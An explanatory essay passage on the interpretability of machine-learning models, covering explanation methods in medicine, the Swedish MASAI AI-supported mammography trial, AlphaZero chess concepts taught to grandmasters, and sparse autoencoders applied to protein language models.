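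According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for cases where people think an explanation has helped them understand a model better, although it has told them little about how the model works. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. The apartment experiments suggest that a fully visible model can also make them harder to recognise.

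Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so the viewer has to guess what the network found in the highlighted area, whereas each input in a patient's record already has a meaning. If an explanation highlights blood sugar and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether these are sensible grounds for the prediction. The doctor might also notice that the model treated a worrying test result as harmless, and decide not to rely on the model for that patient.

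This distinction is reasonable, but it only removes uncertainty about what the inputs mean. A list of the most important inputs can still be wrong about what the model did, and in the asthma case every input had a clear meaning. Cinà and colleagues also compare explanations to p-values, which scientists still use despite their misuse, and recommend training users properly. Experiments would have to show whether training helps doctors enough. As of 2023, Grote knew of no study that had tested whether explanations benefit medical professionals in realistic clinical conditions.

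The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor medical systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare thousands of saliency maps, so an occasional wrong one does little harm. Grote gives the example of a group of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays, many of which relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Saliency maps are good at revealing such obvious mistakes, but they don't show how a model works overall.

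### Testing instead of understanding

If explanations are this unreliable, one could stop asking for them and test the models more thoroughly. Alex John London defends this position with the example of aspirin. Grote calls it reliabilism because it bases trust in a model on its record of being right.

London notes that theories about how the body works are incomplete, and that treatments that should work in theory have often failed in practice. Evidence-based medicine therefore ranks randomised trials above expert opinion and laboratory studies of mechanisms. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, severity of disease and everything else except the treatment, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the treatment. If a trial is enough to justify using a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, it seems inconsistent to require an explanation of how a neural network works.

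Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a broader version. They would trust a model based on validation, robustness checks, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Grote finds these conditions sensible but too vague. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a very poor one would count as reliable.

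Grote's main objection to London is that the results of drug trials carry over to new places better than the results of network trials do. A drug has much the same effect in two hospitals in one city, but a network that works in the first may fail in the second because that hospital uses a different camera or labels its data differently. One network for diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable. Grote also objects that a doctor who knows only a model's track record can do little except defer to it, and that good average performance does not show whether the model is right about a particular patient.

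Cinà and colleagues think a hospital can require both testing and explanations. They note that trials are slow and expensive and that most drug trials fail. Developers could use explanations to find clinically implausible models and discard them before a trial begins. They also think an X-ray machine is a better comparison than a drug, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, and those specialists need to know something about how the machines work to control the ways they can go wrong.

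### A trial with 106,000 women

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden may be the largest success so far for the reliabilist position. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious places on the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a convolutional neural network.

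The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report these results:

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
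|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which they defined in advance as at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The upper end is just below the 20 per cent limit, so the result met the researchers' standard.

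The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a possible increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower (82 compared with 93), but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

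The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from the extra cancers that screening found. The position paper gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74 per cent to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78 per cent. Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have caused harm. The experts think this is likely, because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive. According to Lund University, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, so it would be a considerable gain where radiologists are scarce even if the rate of interval cancers stayed the same.

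The trial tested the software together with the radiologists who used it in a real screening programme, and its conclusions do not depend on an account of how the network works. A heat map or list of weights could not have established them. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks on the images, and it does not show what the network responds to.

The trial gives only a rough idea of when the system will fail. Sensitivity improved across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. About a fifth of the cancers in the AI-supported group were still interval cancers. Radiologists cannot tell from the trial's averages which low scores to doubt, or how the system would perform in a country with different equipment or patients.

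A trial's result may not hold for a newer version of the same software. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5 and 45.0 per cent). Updating the software would change which women have their mammograms read twice, and the effect of that on interval cancers is unknown. Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment in MASAI and the publication of its main result, so nobody can repeat such a trial for every update.

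MASAI also taught doctors very little about breast cancer itself. A score of 10 means that a mammogram has something in common with those of women who had cancer, and the trial shows that acting on this score is useful. The network might rely only on signs that radiologists already know, or it might use a sign that nobody has described. The trial would have had the same result either way. To find such a sign, researchers would have to examine what the network has learned.

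## Scientific findings drawn from large networks

Several research groups have looked for new knowledge in large networks without making them smaller first. Chess suits this work because programs have long played better than people, and anyone can test a proposed move by playing on from it. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the activations of the program's network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, later searched for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

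### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61 per cent against the other. In each position, the researchers compared the continuation that the search rated best with worse ones it had considered.

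They define a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer, that separates the good continuation from the bad ones:

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ contains the layer's activations after t moves of the best continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a worse one. (A list of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a usable version also has to require some minimum difference.) Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 5) for the good continuation and (1, 1, 6) for the bad one. The list (1, 0, 0) gives 2 for the good one and 1 for the bad one. The list (2, 0, 1) gives 9 and 8, which separates them equally well, but its numbers add up to 3 instead of 1, so minimising the sum favours (1, 0, 0). This minimisation sets most of the numbers to zero. The network keeps all its weights, but the description of a concept uses only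 some of a layer's activations. One of the two layers searched has 16,384 activations.

The researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. With the concepts they kept, it improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

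To test novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests. But the novelty test relies on what grandmasters have played, so an idea they know but rarely get the chance to use could pass as new.

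In one of the paper's examples, the grandmaster moves a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing. Schut and colleagues find it hard to describe what this position has in common with others that illustrate the same concept.

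### Four world champions

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
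| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with eight gains, three ties and two losses making a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement, but far weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

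It is less clear what the players learned. The study included a control in which the early version of AlphaZero trained on random positions, but it had no control for the grandmasters. They may simply have learned that the answers to these puzzles tend to be slow, odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think grandmasters look for such moves anyway, and they call the study a proof of concept. The study also tested only whether the players could find AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games afterwards.

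If the players learned something, they learned it from examples. Neither they nor the researchers had to read any of the network's weights, so the examples were a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Biologists cannot check an idea as easily as chess players can, but they can compare it with large databases of what proteins do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied ESM-2-8M, which has six layers and describes each amino acid with 320 activations per layer. Because of superposition, few of these activations correspond to a single biological property.

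A sparse autoencoder rewrites the 320 activations as a longer list of features, about 10,000 in this case, nearly all of which are zero for any given amino acid:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant list. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. Training searches for directions that reproduce the activations closely with few active features, usually by penalizing the features' total strength.

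Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations 1.6 and 1.2, and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It could reproduce the activations by using (1, 0) at strength 1.6 and (0, 1) at strength 1.2, or by using only (0.8, 0.6) at strength 2. Training favours the single feature because the total strength is 2 instead of 2.8. If (0.8, 0.6) corresponds to a binding site, the feature's strength represents that site separately, which neither unit's activation did.

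This method makes a network easier to read by adding weights. Turning a layer's 320 activations into 10,000 features takes about 3.2 million weights, and turning them back takes about another 3.2 million. The total for all six layers is nearly 40 million, about five times as many as the protein model itself has.

### Features that match known biology

Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins. They scored each match with

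F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that have the annotation. Recall is usually the share of annotated positions at which the feature is active, but this gives low scores to very specific features. One feature was active at two positions in each of 45 proteins that cut and rejoin DNA. The annotated regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both figures to 1. This is sensible for such a feature, but it overstates the recall of a feature that is active in each region only by chance.

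In the best layer, 2,548 features scored above 0.5 for some annotation, compared with at most 46 of the original units. There are about 32 times as many features as units, so the shares are much closer, at about 25 and 14 per cent. The increase in the kinds of annotation, from 15 to 143, is more impressive.

With 10,000 features and 433 annotations, there are more than four million possible matches per layer, and some will occur by chance. Simon and Zou therefore required each match to hold on a second set of proteins. They also repeated the analysis on a model with shuffled weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. None of the shuffled model's features matched an annotation, although hundreds of these features responded to a single type of amino acid.

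A feature can match an annotation without affecting the model's output. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, similarly warns that although attention weights in protein models line up with a protein's structure, this does not prove that the models rely on structure. Simon and Zou found that changing the strength of certain features at one amino acid also changed the model's predictions for others, which is some evidence that those features do affect its output.

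ESM-2-8M is smaller than AlexNet, so it is a weak test of sparse autoencoders on large networks. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to a version of ESM-2 with three billion parameters. The structure-prediction program ESMFold is built on this version. Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to Evo 2, a DNA language model with billions of parameters, and reported features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes.

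### Features that suggest something new

Agreement with a database shows that the method can find what biologists already know. New knowledge would have to come from the features that don't match Swiss-Prot annotations, which make up more than four-fifths of the total. Simon and Zou had a general-purpose language model describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activated each one to different degrees. They then used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the features, and the median correlation with the actual values was 0.72. A description can therefore be accurate about when a feature is active, but biologists still have to find out whether the proteins that activate it share a function.

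If a feature is active at nearly every known example of a binding site, and also in a protein with no such annotation, the database may be missing that annotation. Other features might point to unknown patterns. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. Even a list of good candidates would be useful, because finding short functional patterns by experiment is slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of such patterns in plants, animals and other complex organisms had only about 350 by 2025.

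Some later work compares features with laboratory measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses experiments in which researchers measured how well many variants of a protein worked. Changing one amino acid can weaken a feature at many positions in the chain. Variants that silenced a feature linked to a known function at more positions had lost more of their function in the laboratory. The autoencoder had not been trained on these measurements, so they provide an independent test. The result confirms that the features track protein function, but biologists already knew what these features meant.

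*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to a new finding. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and drug developers want ones that stay folded when heated. Some model features associated with high stability matched known causes, such as chemical bonds that hold parts of the chain together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability, which the paper calls "candidate stabilizing residues". Experts had to interpret the features by hand. A laboratory could test a candidate by replacing that amino acid and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds. Researchers have already done laboratory experiments in cancer cells to test MDM4, a gene that P-NET ranked highly.

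### Evidence that connects a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is what she calls link uncertainty, rather than the network's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors have plenty of evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its calculations. Another example is a network that its developers said could infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little independent evidence about what the network could be detecting, which might have been hairstyles or the way people pose.

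Her argument explains why a reader could learn nothing about medicine from the six-weight network when its inputs were two unlabelled columns, and why AlphaZero is a favourable case. The rules of chess define the whole phenomenon, and AlphaZero learned by playing the game rather than from records of it. ESM-2 learned only from protein sequences produced by evolution. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together, rather than the physics of folding. If a feature is active at two distant positions, those positions may touch in the folded protein, or the proteins may just share an ancestor. Measuring the protein's structure might show which explanation is right, but reading more of the network's weights would not.

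Still, a model's complexity makes it harder to find out which links are weak, because a doctor can't ask for evidence about a pattern that nobody has noticed. The pneumonia researchers could question the asthma rule because they had seen it in a readable model.

### Short formulas and known mechanisms

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reach a conclusion close to Sullivan's by looking at very short models. They reviewed 16 papers on programs that search for equations in data. All 16 treated a compact equation as interpretable, and only two also considered whether its terms had physical meaning.

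Rowan and Doostan imagine an experiment in which someone pushes on the end of a beam with force F and measures how far it bends. A program fits the formula

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the formula predicts that the beam bends furthest at a force of 10 and is straight again at 20. An engineer will see that this is absurd and will not trust the formula for large forces. The engineer can recognize the two terms as ordinary elasticity and a stiffening effect, but only because engineers already knew about both. Now let F be the hours a student spends revising and u the student's test result. The formula is just as short, but it is no longer obvious what its terms stand for or whether the decline after ten hours is an error.

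Their historical example is Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance a from the sun. (For an elliptical orbit, a is half the longest diameter.) Kepler had no idea why this was so. Newton derived it about 70 years later. For a circular orbit, setting the sun's gravitational pull equal to the force needed to keep the planet on its path gives

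GMm/a² = m(2π/T)²a, and therefore T² = (4π²/GM)a³

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass and m the planet's. The derivation shows that the planet's mass makes no difference and that the constant depends on the mass of the sun. The same law must then hold for the moons of Jupiter, with a different constant. None of this is in Kepler's formula, although it is as short as Newton's.

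Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model in the physical sciences is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured component of a theory derived from those principles. This definition doesn't depend on size. A large neural network that computes how much energy a stretched material stores would count as interpretable, because mechanics already includes that quantity, but a short formula with an unfamiliar term would not. Gambhir and colleagues would describe much of this as explainability, but they also hold that people must understand at least part of a model's structure before they can connect it to physics.

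The definition clearly separates a formula from a mechanism, but it overlooks that small models can make failures easier to anticipate. A reader can see where the beam formula fails just by looking at it, while knowing that a network computes stored energy does not help anyone see where the network goes wrong. Rowan and Doostan correctly reply that no model, however simple, is guaranteed to hold outside its data, but it is still useful to anticipate a failure.

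They also accept the awkward consequence that new basic principles are not interpretable when scientists first discover them. They still find short formulas useful, because somebody may one day derive one from deeper principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, while nobody is likely to derive a deep network's long chain of calculations. By this argument, a large network is acceptable as long as the result it produces is short. Biologists can seldom derive their findings from physics, and usually establish a mechanism by experiment.

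### What the features leave unread

A supporter of small models can object that an extracted feature explains only one part of a network. The autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, most of its features have no annotation, and a list of features does not show how one layer computes them from the previous one. *PLM-eXplain* splits a protein model's activations into a part that known properties describe and a remainder that they do not. Even a familiar structure can be hard to recognise from individual features. A forum post about a method called the Gram lens reports a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids in a protein model's representation of the alpha helix, a common spiral shape. The post suggests that the whole pattern represents the helix, in which case a reader would have to find every relevant autoencoder feature to recognise it.

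None of these studies meets the standard set by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who consider an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the network's output is not enough. A list of features identifies some of the quantities in the network's calculation but does not show how the network calculates or uses them. The AlphaZero concepts have the same limitation, since they separate good plans from bad ones but do not show how the network distinguishes them.

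How much this matters depends on what people want from the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain networks themselves and treat the subject a network is applied to as secondary, whereas a biologist cares mainly about the subject. If an experiment confirms that a certain amino acid makes nanobodies more stable, the finding holds whatever the rest of the network does. Gambhir and colleagues likewise think that partly understanding a model can be enough to connect it to science. They consider the structure-prediction program AlphaFold extremely hard to interpret, but scientists can still relate its predictions to the fact that amino acids close together in a folded protein tend to have correlated mutations.

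The objection is stronger when people rely on the network's predictions. A hospital that understood nine tenths of a model could still harm patients because of a pattern in the other tenth. Scientists who stop at the features that match a database would also miss any biology that nobody has described yet, because it would be among the remaining features.
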